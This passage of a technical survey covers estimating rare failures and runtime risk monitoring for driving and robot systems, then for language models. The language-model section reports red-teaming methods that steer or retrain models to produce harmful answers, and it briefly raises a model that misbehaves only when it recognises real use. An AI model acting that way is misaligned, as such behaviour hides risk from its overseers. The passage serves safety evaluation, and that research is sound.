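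The method then chooses situations that are both likely to fail and unlike those already tested. Across tasks in driving, robot manipulation and walking, it found up to twice as many failures as random testing and other active methods with the same number of target tests, but in two of the four tasks the target was itself a simulation. The method looks for failures so that they can be repaired, and it does not estimate μ.

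Methods also miss a third kind of failure, one that the failure criterion doesn't cover. In the trucking trial, only a collision with the vehicle cutting in counted as a failure. If the truck had avoided it by braking so hard that a car behind ran into the trailer, the run would have counted as safe. Every method in this section gives such a run zero weight. Also measuring near misses, as Warner and colleagues did, catches some of these cases, but someone still has to think of each harm and describe it precisely enough for a program to detect.

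A very small estimate of μ can be statistically sound and still be far below the rate of harm on the road, because it can leave out situations and kinds of harm. Finding these omissions takes data from real operation for the situations and people who know what can go wrong for the harms.

### When Monte Carlo finds nothing

Defenders of guided testing can reply that even a test that misses half of the failure modes often finds more than plain Monte Carlo, which found no failures in 2,000 runs of the truck or in 10 million runs of the faulty multirotor controller.

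This reply is convincing for a developer who wants to find failures and repair them. With the multirotor bug, for example, any one of the failures would have led an engineer to the sign error. A developer who misses a mode loses a chance to repair it, but the failures already found are still real.

The reply is weaker when the purpose is to estimate μ. In the example with boundaries at 4 and −3, plain Monte Carlo is much better than the guided test, since 10,000 runs would produce about 14 failures, nearly all on the left. The reply is strongest if the boundaries move to 6 and −5, where the true μ is 2.9 × 10^-7 and 10,000 ordinary runs have a 99.7% chance of finding no failures. A tester who finds none can conclude only that μ is below 3 × 10^-4, a bound about 1,000 times too high. A guided test centred on 6 gives an estimate of 9.9 × 10^-10, about 290 times too low, with a small reported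 error. The guided estimate is closer in proportion, but someone deciding whether to release the system would be safer using the Monte Carlo bound.

Together, the two results give lower and upper limits on μ. An importance-sampling estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it is more than 20 times μ is at most 5%. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower limit on μ at 95% confidence, no matter how many modes the test has missed. The ordinary runs give the upper limit. In the last example, μ lies between 5 × 10^-11 and 3 × 10^-4, with 95% confidence in each limit separately. Reporting only the guided estimate would hide most of that range. Lowering the upper limit requires either more ordinary runs or an assumption about where the remaining failures can be.

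## Watching for high-risk states while the system runs

During operation, a monitor has to score the current situation before it changes, often within milliseconds, which leaves no time to simulate thousands of possible futures. If the score is high enough, the system may brake, hand control to a more cautious program or ask a person to take over. Because the monitor sees only sensor readings, the best score it can give is an average of f over all the states that fit them:

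risk(o) = Σ P(s | o) · f(s),

where o stands for the observations so far. Suppose a parked van hides the kerb. Once in 1,000 passes, a pedestrian behind it is about to step out, in which case f is 0.5, and otherwise f is close to zero. The best possible score is then 0.0005 on every pass, including the one where the pedestrian is there. More training can't improve this score, but a sensor that sees past the van could.

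### Computing risk from a motion model

A program can calculate the risk of a collision directly if a model can predict how others will move. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (Weiss and Behl, 2025) does this for a racing car overtaking an opponent. The calculation uses the car's planned path for the next six seconds and a bell curve for the opponent's position at each moment, with the curve widening over time. It needs no training data, although the model that predicts the opponent's motion may.

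1. Choose 24 moments within the six seconds.
2. At each moment, represent the opponent's car by its four corners and its centre. Calculate the probability that each of these five points lies inside the rectangle that the overtaking car will occupy, using a weighted sum over a 12 × 12 grid in place of random sampling.
3. Combine the five probabilities, as if they were independent, into the probability P that the cars overlap at that moment.
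4. Convert P into a collision rate, λ = P/(1 − P), and add it up over time. The probability of a collision during the manoeuvre is 1 − e^(−∫λ dt).

Weiss and Behl tested this on 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One video game. They centred the prediction on the opponent's recorded path. For the reference values, they sampled 2,000 possible opponent paths per manoeuvre and checked each for a collision at 128 moments.

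| Method | Mean absolute error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Grid sums and collision rate | 0.065 | 1 ms |
| The same, with sampling in steps 2 and 3 | 0.058 | 8 ms |
| Best earlier method | 0.135 | 1.2 ms |
| Treating each moment as independent | 0.450 | 0.4 ms |
| Dense Monte Carlo (the reference) | – | 55.2 ms |

Racing planners make up to 50 decisions a second, or one every 20 ms, so dense Monte Carlo is too slow for them.

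Treating the moments as independent greatly overestimates the risk. If the cars overlap with probability 0.1 at each of 24 moments, independence gives a collision probability of 92%. But an opponent who is in the way at one moment is usually still there at the next, so the true value could be close to 10%. Step 4 reduces the overestimate but still gives 49% when P = 0.1 throughout the six seconds. It also treats P/(1 − P), which has no units, as a rate per second, so measuring time in other units would change the answer. Accurate sampling in steps 2 and 3 reduces the error only from 0.065 to 0.058, which suggests that most of the remaining error comes from step 4.

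An average error of 6.5 percentage points is little evidence that the method can distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. The reference values also come from the same predicted motion, so the test doesn't measure how well that prediction matches how real opponents move.

Similar calculations can account for how severe a collision would be. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the expected severity of a collision. The method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles and gives each pair of circles its own severity function, so a front-to-side collision can count for more than a front-to-rear one. Because the circles extend beyond the vehicles' real outlines, the method overestimates the chance of a collision.

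### Inferring the hidden state

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where the sensors may be wrong about where things are. In one test case, an aircraft lands while vehicles move across the runway. The monitor uses a *hidden Markov model*, which contains the possible states, the probability of moving from each state to the next, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

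For example, suppose a vehicle was waiting beside the runway a moment ago and has since started to cross with probability 0.05. The camera reports "crossing" 80% of the time when the vehicle is crossing and 10% of the time when it is waiting. After one such report, the probability that it is really crossing is

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30.

If the risk of a collision is 0.5 when the vehicle is crossing and 0.01 when it is waiting, the monitor's estimate is about 0.15. The monitor updates this estimate with every new reading.

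Skurka and colleagues supply the list of states and possible transitions, and learn the probabilities from simulated runs. Rarely visited states provide few examples, so the method stores each probability as an interval, which narrows as data accumulate. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with these intervals. If the probability that the vehicle starts to cross is known only to be between 0.02 and 0.10, the risk lies between 0.08 and 0.24, and the monitor reports 0.24. During training, the program searches for sequences of observations where the range of possible risk is widest and runs more simulations near the states involved.

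The researchers compared their learned monitor with an ideal monitor that knows the true probabilities. In an airport model with 1,170 states, the learned monitor received 15 observations and estimated the risk over the next 25 steps. In this and most other tests, it missed fewer dangerous sequences than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, with only slightly more false alarms. The exception was a game of snakes and ladders in which the researchers had withheld part of the state from the learner. In a test with two robots, an ordinary hidden Markov model, which uses single numbers instead of intervals, underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences. Monitors trained directly on the observations, without a model of the states, were less accurate.

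In one typical test, each estimate took 20 ms, compared with 1.8 ms for the ordinary model. The number of states is a greater obstacle. With 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal, and with 21,520 states the learning did not finish within 12 hours. Even the two-vehicle version of the left-turn problem had 810,000 states. The monitor is also guaranteed not to underestimate the risk only if the true probabilities lie inside the learned intervals. Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true values as the data grow without limit, but this does not guarantee that intervals learned from a finite data set contain those values.

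### Learning from successful and failed runs

Robots that handle everyday objects are hard to describe with a list of states. Many now use a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) monitors such a model with a small second network, which takes the internal activity of the model's last layer at each step and returns a failure score. The second network is trained on successful and failed runs, which need to be labeled only by how they ended, not by when they started to go wrong.

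Gu and colleagues designed SAFE as a single monitor that would also work on new tasks. In simulation, they held out three of ten tasks in one benchmark and one of four in another. On a real robot arm, they collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks and held out three tasks. They measured how often a monitor's score peaks higher in a randomly chosen failed run than in a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. On new tasks in simulation, the better version of SAFE averaged 78%. The best alternative, which compares the policy's activity with stored examples, averaged 74%, and measures of the policy's uncertainty about its own output averaged 54% to 62%. SAFE adds less than 1 ms per decision.

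Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, add a prediction of what the robot's next actions will lead to. Their monitor has two parts:

1. The *detector* compresses the current camera images into a short list of numbers and converts it into a risk. For training, the target is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one.
2. The *predictor* takes the detector's list and the actions that the robot is about to carry out, usually the next ten. It predicts what the list will be after those actions, and the detector converts this prediction into a future risk.

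The monitor raises an alarm if either risk crosses its threshold. It doesn't use the policy's internal activity, so it can also be used on a black-box system.

Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on four combinations of policy and simulated tasks, with about 190 to 300 training runs for each. They measured accuracy in two ways. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Their main measure also gives more credit for earlier alarms, so a failure detected halfway through a run gets half credit. A monitor that never sounds an alarm and one that always sounds an alarm at the first step both score 0.5 on this main measure.

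| Policy and tasks | Main measure, ReAP | Main measure, best other monitor | Balanced accuracy, ReAP | Average first alarm in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 33% of the way through |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 40% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 31% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 59% |

At least one other monitor had higher balanced accuracy than ReAP in three of the four cases. ReAP's main advantage is that it raises alarms earlier with similar accuracy.

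The predictor uses the actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, its score on the main measure fell from 0.68 to 0.62. When they retrained it without actions, it scored 0.52, hardly better than a predictor that never sounds an alarm.

On a real two-armed robot, balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, with 40 test runs per task. The detector takes about 10 ms, and the predictor adds 14 ms to the policy's own 67 ms. The robot recorded the alarms without acting on them, so the test doesn't show how many failures a response would have prevented.

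### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one time window in 10,000 precedes a failure. A monitor detects 99% of these windows and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. Out of a million windows, 100 precede a failure, and the monitor detects 99 of them. It also gives a false alarm in 1% of the remaining 999,900, or 9,999 windows. The share of alarms that are right is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

If each window lasts a second, a false alarm sounds about every 100 seconds, while a failure occurs once in nearly three hours. A person watching the system would probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

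Better detection hardly helps, because even if a monitor never missed a failure, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Adding a second check of the same quality would also make about half of the alarms correct, provided that its errors were independent of the first monitor's. But two monitors that use the same camera are likely to share some errors.

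Tests of monitors usually contain far more failures than real operation does, which makes the alarms look more reliable. In one of ReAP's tests, 75 of 150 runs failed. At one setting, the monitor detected 62 of the failures (83%) and gave false alarms in 21 of the successful runs (28%), so 75% of its alarms were right. If only one run in 1,000 failed, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make only 0.3% of its alarms right. Balanced accuracy and SAFE's comparison of failed with successful runs don't depend on how common failures are, so neither would show this drop.

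The scores need the same correction. A network trained on equal numbers of failing and safe windows may return 0.9 for a situation, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If one window in 10,000 is a failing one in operation, multiplying the odds by 1/9,999 gives the corrected probability, about 0.09%. This correction assumes that failing and safe windows look the same in operation as they did in training.

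A low share of correct alarms can be acceptable if the response does little harm compared with the failure it prevents, as in the earlier comparison of an emergency stop with a collision. Slowing down slightly may be worthwhile at a much lower threshold.

### Thresholds and warning time

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but leaves less time to respond. This tradeoff remains in the toy walk even when the monitor has the exact position and the exact f. Every failing run passes through every position, so an alarm at any position catches all failures.

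| Alarm at position | Runs from position 1 that trigger it | Alarms followed by failure | Average steps from alarm to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 0.24% | 16 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 12 |
| 7 | 0.36% | 7.9% | 7.4 |
| 9 | 0.065% | 43% | 2.5 |

The third column is f at the alarm position. Most early alarms are false even with a perfect score, because most runs that reach position 5 recover on their own.

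The minimum warning time depends on the response to the alarm. If the crosswalk car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 1.6 seconds and 9 metres to stop. A later alarm can reduce the speed of a collision, but braking alone can't prevent it. A human driver would need extra time to react.

Measuring warning time requires deciding when a failure began, so Liu and colleagues had an AI model estimate this from images of the failed runs. On average, ReAP's alarms came about 43 frames before the estimated start for OpenVLA, or 8% of the run's length, and about 24 frames before it for π0. These averages leave out the failures that ReAP missed, about a fifth of the total in both cases. The predictor looks only one action ahead for OpenVLA, so most of the 43 frames can't come from looking ahead. They probably come from the detector's training, which teaches it to recognize early signs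 that a run will fail.

The training target greatly affects when the first alarm comes. When Liu and colleagues trained SAFE's network with a target of 1 throughout each failed run, as Gu and colleagues had done, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on OpenVLA, better than ReAP's 0.77. However, its first alarm came 93% of the way through a failed run on average. With the rising target, the first alarm came at 64%, but balanced accuracy fell to 0.69. Liu and colleagues used the rising target for SAFE in their main comparison.

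### What conformal prediction guarantees

Gu and colleagues choose the threshold by *conformal prediction*, which limits the false-alarm rate however the scores are distributed. In its simplest form, the tester records the highest score, or peak, in each of n successful runs that the monitor did not train on. If α is the acceptable false-alarm rate, the threshold is the k-th smallest peak, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 19 runs and α = 0.05, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest peak. A new successful run gives a false alarm only if its peak is the highest of all 20, which has a probability of 1 in 20.

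This reasoning requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the new run is as likely as any of the others to take each place in the ranking. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. Scores often rise even during successful runs, so Gu and colleagues use a threshold that varies with time. They set its height from whole runs, so the guarantee applies to whole runs too. If they instead set a separate threshold for each moment, with a 1% false-alarm rate at each of 100 independent moments, 63% of successful runs would have at least one false alarm.

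The guarantee covers only successful runs. It doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses, and it doesn't make the scores calibrated probabilities. It also holds only on average over the calibration sets the tester might have collected. With 19 runs, there is a 14% chance that the actual false-alarm rate is above 10%.

Guaranteeing a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data, because k can't be larger than n. A rate of 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 successful runs. For two of their real-robot tasks, Liu and colleagues had 20 calibration runs and used about 14 of them to set the height of the threshold. With 14 runs, the lowest rate that conformal prediction can guarantee is 1 in 15, or 6.7%. Liu and colleagues use a simpler rule for the height and state that it has no such guarantee.

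Combining monitors also weakens the guarantee. If the detector and the predictor each give false alarms in at most a fraction α of successful runs, together they can give false alarms in up to 2α of them. In the test with 28% false alarms, α was 0.15, and the detector and predictor each gave false alarms in 17% to 19% of successful runs on their own.

Exchangeability fails when conditions change. Gu and colleagues set their thresholds on familiar tasks and then tested the monitor on new ones, where the guarantee doesn't apply. In a similar test, Liu and colleagues set the thresholds on the new tasks but did not retrain the monitor. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.77 when it was trained on all the tasks.

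### Switching between two policies

An alarm can also hand control to a policy that has trained for difficult situations. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use one failure score both to collect training data for such a policy and to decide when to use it. They extend the approach of dense reinforcement learning from driving to other robots. They describe the score as a ranking and not a calibrated probability, partly because they change the balance of failures and successes in the training data. The method has five steps:

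1. Run the current policy and record each situation and its outcome.
2. Train a small network, the *criticality model*, to score situations by whether failure follows.
3. Select new training situations by defensive importance sampling, with a proposal based on the score.
4. Train a *specialist* policy on the selected situations, using the importance weights p/q to bring their frequencies closer to normal.
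5. During operation, use the specialist when the score is above a threshold and the original policy otherwise. This switch is the *gate*.

They repeated the first four steps six times for a simulated four-legged robot on rough ground, 17 times for a simulated arm pushed by random forces as it works, and once for each of three other sets of tasks. In those three, the policy learns by imitating experts, so the specialist learns from expert demonstrations and the failed runs train only the score.

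For comparison, He and colleagues also trained a policy on randomly selected situations and put it behind the same kind of gate.

| Task | Original policy fails | Random data, with gate | Guided data, with gate | Reduction from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 0.036% | 0.034% | 0.015% | 59% |
| Simulated arm | 5.8% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 64% |
| LIBERO | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 25% |
| RoboTwin | 14.4% | 14.0% | 13.3% | 8% |
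| Real arm placing a banana on a plate | 11.2% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 67% |

The reductions were therefore 59–67% for walking and handling objects, and 8–25% on the two simulated benchmarks for vision-language-action models.

The simulated arm provides the clearest evidence that guided data help. After 12 rounds with the same training settings, the failure rate was 2.3% with guided data and 3.4% with random data, based on 25,000 runs for each of two tasks. The specialist was in control throughout, so the gate can't explain the difference. The evidence from the four-legged robot is less clear because about 45% of the total reduction came from lowering the gate's threshold after training, and the guided and random versions used different training settings.

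The other results are less certain. On LIBERO, the advantage over random data with a gate was 0.28 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.67. On RoboTwin, the gate sent 124 of 1,000 runs to the specialist, which succeeded in 19 where the original policy had failed and failed in 8 where the original policy had succeeded. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The real arm had only 50 trials, equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones because their importance weights were uneven. The interval for its advantage over random data runs from 0 to 9.9 points.

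The eight new failures on RoboTwin also show a limit of the gate. A high score means the original policy is likely to fail, but the specialist might not do better. Choosing the better policy would require a score for each.

The score takes less than 0.5 ms to compute for up to 10,000 situations. However, the gates for LIBERO and RoboTwin use exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras.

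### Critical and ordinary coverage

On LIBERO and RoboTwin, the specialist alone failed more often than the original policy, at 2.1% against 1.9% and 16.3% against 14.4%. He and colleagues illustrate a likely reason with a small controlled test. A network has to classify points on a plane. One simple rule is right for most of the plane, but ten small critical regions break it. Both training sets have 110 examples per batch, 10 critical and 100 ordinary:

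- Set A draws all its critical examples from one region and its ordinary examples from ten regions.
- Set B draws its critical examples from all ten regions and its ordinary examples from only one.

| Accuracy, average of ten repetitions | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine critical regions missing from set A | 45% | 77% |
| Ordinary regions | 92% | 71% |

If the mix in operation were 10 to 1, as in the batches, the network trained on set A would be right 89% of the time and the one trained on set B 71%. A perfect gate that chose between them would raise accuracy to 91%. Without a gate that sends it only the critical cases, the network trained on set B would lose most of its benefit.

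The test shows that varied critical examples help only where the training set covers the relevant regions, and that they can displace ordinary examples. The result is unsurprising because set B contains the nine regions used for the comparison. The test also doesn't use the criticality model to select examples, so it provides no evidence that the model finds varied failures in practice.

### How acting on a score changes it

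A failure score describes a system under a particular policy. Once an alarm changes what the system does, the system visits different states, and the same state can lead to a different outcome. Suppose a gate in the toy walk hands control to a fallback whenever f is at least 0.01, which is at position 5 and above. The fallback steps up with probability 0.2 instead of 0.3 and returns control when the marker drops below position 5.

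| Position | f without the fallback | f with the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00028 | 0.000025 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.0013 |
| 7 | 0.079 | 0.016 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The old score is now 11 times too high at position 5 but only 1.7 times too high at position 9, so dividing every score by the same number can't correct it. Runs also reach position 7 less than half as often as before, so there is less new data about the most dangerous positions.

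Retraining on the new runs gives the estimates in the right-hand column, which are correct as forecasts but dangerous to use for controlling the gate. With the same threshold of 0.01, the fallback would now take over only at position 7. Position 5 looks safe because the fallback was protecting it, and removing that protection raises the overall failure probability from 0.000025 to 0.000072. The gate therefore needs an estimate of what would happen without the fallback. A tester can get one in simulation by switching the fallback off in some runs, but doing this on a real vehicle could cause the accidents the fallback is there to prevent.

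In their repeated experiments, He and colleagues collect new runs and labels after each update to the specialist. They did not run a version that kept the first score throughout, so their results don't show how much the new labels helped. ReAP gives some indirect evidence of how well an old score works for a different policy. A monitor trained on OpenVLA's runs had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 when it watched π0, compared with 0.87 for one trained on π0's own runs. A monitor trained on π0's runs had a balanced accuracy of 0.68 when it watched OpenVLA, compared with 0.77 for one trained on OpenVLA's own runs. The old monitors remained useful, but their thresholds came from the old policy's runs, so any conformal guarantee would have to be established again with runs of the new policy.

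## Estimating rare failures of language models

A language model that answers enough requests will show behaviour too rare for an ordinary test to reveal. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with probability 10^-6 per message would occur about 2,500 times a day, yet a test of 1,000 messages would miss it 99.9% of the time.

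A model can still fail on a prompt it seems to handle safely, because models normally choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each. For comparison, they had each model answer each request once, always choosing the most probable next word.

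| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

### Text as states and disturbances

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The tester specifies a distribution D over inputs and a property C that an output either has or lacks. The task is to estimate

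μ = P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D,

where M(x) is the model's output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this *low probability estimation*.

The state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and the disturbance is the next token. The failure probability of an unfinished answer follows the same recursion as in the toy walk, with the average taken over all possible next tokens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* notes that the small model GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible answers of only ten tokens.

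Language models are easier to test than cars in one respect, because the model computes the exact probability of every next token, so testers don't have to estimate that part of the nominal distribution. Testers still have to assume a distribution of prompts. Some researchers fix the prompt and estimate how often the answer fails, while others vary the prompt.

### Searching for inputs and extrapolating from activations

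Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, varied the prompt. Their models always output the most probable next token, and a "failure" was the output of one particular token. The models had one, two or four layers and were far smaller than commercial ones. Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including ones of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and Spanish words. They drew each input token independently, so most inputs were not meaningful text.

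Each model was run on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution to measure the true probabilities of its output tokens. For each model and distribution, 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 were then selected. Each estimation method was allowed 65,536 model runs, so few that plain Monte Carlo would almost always return zero.

A model gives every possible next token a number, called a *logit*, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable. Two of the methods use the target token's logit to choose inputs for importance sampling:

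- The independent-token method estimates how much each possible input token raises the target's logit on average, and makes the helpful tokens more common. It can't represent combinations of tokens that matter only together.
- The Metropolis–Hastings method draws whole inputs in proportion to p(x)·e^(L(x)/T), where L is the target's logit and T controls how strongly the logit counts. A Markov chain changes one token at a time to reach such inputs.

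The other two methods don't look for a failing input. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, and extrapolates to where the gap is zero. The second, *quadratic logit decomposition*, uses the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while producing an output. It splits the final activation for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other input. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token.

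For example, suppose a token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual in one input in 10,000, independently of the other. The token's true probability is then 10^-8, so a sample of 65,536 inputs would almost certainly not contain an input that produces it. But the sample would contain about 6.6 unusual cases of each part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, about 43 of which would produce the token.

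Both importance-sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition. The bell curve method did worst, only slightly better than giving every token the same estimate. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the independent-token version did better on the smaller models and Metropolis–Hastings did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens.

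Extrapolation remains of interest because importance sampling has to find at least one failing input. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, and one particular output counts as a failure. No search would find a failing input, but treating the output as random gives the probability of failure immediately. A model that behaved badly only when it recognised that it was in real use could pose a similar problem, if its triggers were too hard for a search to find.

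### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

If the true probability is 10^-9 and the estimate is 10^-5, the squared error is only about 10^-10, although the estimate is 10,000 times too high. Wu and Hilton therefore used the *Itakura–Saito loss*,

μ/m − ln(μ/m) − 1,

where m is the estimate. This depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and it penalises underestimates more than overestimates. It is infinite when m is zero, however, and importance sampling often returned zero. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton first fitted a correction to each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester in practice would not have.

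Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that needs no such correction:

loss = μ^(α−2) · ∫ (t − μ) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = μ to t = m.

The integral adds up the distance from the true value over the probabilities between μ and m. Dividing by (t + ε)^α gives more weight to errors towards zero, and the small constant ε keeps the result finite when m = 0. The factor in front makes a tenfold error count about the same at 10^-5 as at 10^-9. The tester chooses α to set how much more an underestimate is penalized than an overestimate. If ε is negligible, the losses are as follows.

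| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equivalent to squared error) | 40.5 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.72 | 16 |

Squared error thus penalises the overestimate 100 times as heavily as the underestimate, whereas a safety test usually needs to penalise underestimates more. Parulekar and Liu set ε to 3.5 × 10^-12 at α = 1.5. With these values, an estimate of zero for an event with probability 10^-9 has a loss of about 30, ten times the loss for a tenfold error.

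### Splitting activations

Subset simulation makes small changes to the most dangerous inputs, but a token can't change by a small amount. Parulekar and Liu therefore apply the method to the model's final activations, which are continuous. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce and use it as the nominal distribution. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. The last level is zero because the model outputs the target token once the score reaches it.

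They tested this on Wu and Hilton's models and distributions. With α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its estimates tend to be too high. Its two parts are uncorrelated but not independent, and it overestimates most for the rarest tokens. A tester who most fears missing a danger might accept this bias, but it isn't guaranteed to occur with another model.

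Splitting activations also loses the guarantee of being correct on average for real inputs, because the fitted distribution is only approximate and some of the activations it produces may not correspond to any text. Comparisons for the rarest events are uncertain too, because at a probability of 10^-9, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four occurrences, which gives the "true" value a relative error of about 48%.

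### Splitting unfinished answers

Liu and colleagues fix the prompt and apply splitting to the answer as the model writes it. Their *weighted ensemble* method pauses a batch of answers at regular intervals and sorts the partial answers into groups. Each group gets about the same number of continuations, which share the group's total weight equally. A small group that seems likely to fail therefore gets many continuations, each with a low weight. The final weights of the failing answers add up to an estimate of μ that is correct on average, however the program forms the groups.

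The method was tested on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. For one opening, the story turned toxic with a probability of about 1.24 × 10^-5. Each estimate used 14,336 samples, and the table shows how many times as many samples plain Monte Carlo would need for the same variance.

| Basis for the groups | Gain over Monte Carlo |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 |
| Toxicity of the text so far | 0.38 |
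| Activations at first, toxicity later (three versions) | 1.0, 2.0 and 2.2 |

Toxicity alone is a poor guide because it measures what the story already contains, whereas f measures what is likely to follow. Activations contain some information about what the model will write next.

A single estimate from even the best version was typically off by about 160%. Liu and colleagues also tried two importance-sampling methods, one of them from Angell and colleagues. The reported scatter implies that both did worse than plain Monte Carlo on this prompt, with gains of about 0.5 and 0.6. Averaged over 40 repetitions, the three activation-based versions came within 1% to 4% of the reference value. This agreement is partly luck because the reference comes from only about 13 toxic stories and has an error of about 28%.

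Splitting is more useful when the definition of failure changes after the test. For another opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold until failures were 6.6 times as common and recalculated μ from the old samples. The importance-sampling estimates were about 60% too low because their proposals had concentrated on the original failures. The activation-based splitting estimates were within about 2% of the reference.

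### Making harmful answers more common

Angell and colleagues use an unsafe version of the model as the proposal. To create this version, they compute the average difference between the model's activations on unsafe and safe examples, then add a multiple of it to the activations as the model generates text. To keep the importance weights moderate, they can mix this version with the original model or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using the cross-entropy method.

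The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The reported estimates include probabilities of around 10^-4, obtained from 500 answers. At that probability, 10,000 ordinary answers contain only about one failure, so the comparison is a weak check on any single prompt.

*Iterative Unalignment* retrains the model to produce the failure, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. The method can start without an example of the failure, but it needs a related signal to guide training, such as the probability of a key word. When the failure was the appearance of a single token with probability between 10^-9 and 10^-7, the method reduced total computation by a median factor of about 5,700.

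The researchers chose such events because they could verify the probabilities. At each step, the model outputs the probability that the token comes next, so even a run in which it never appears helps estimate μ. The efficiency gains were much smaller for more complicated events. When three given tokens had to appear in any order, the method was 11 times as efficient as Monte Carlo on the rarest event but less efficient on the other four. No answer was longer than 50 tokens.

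The researchers also tested the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026), which uses a Markov chain to change complete answers. The method worked for moderately rare events but found none with a probability below about 10^-5.

### From a small test to deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study how risk grows with the number of prompts. For each test prompt x, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour being studied. This is f(x) when the run starts from x. They then forecast how much worse the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is likely to be than the riskiest of 1,000.

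They rely on *extreme-value theory*, which says that under fairly general conditions the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, for the score −ln(−ln f). The score of the riskiest prompt then rises in a straight line with ln n, where n is the number of prompts, so

−ln f_max(n) = C·n^(−k).

They find the constants C and k by fitting the line to the ten riskiest test prompts. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10^-8 among 100 prompts and 10^-6 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is about 4 × 10^-4 for 100,000 prompts and 0.003 for a million.

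In the main tests, an AI model wrote prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for much larger sets, and compared these with forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the scores. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
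|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
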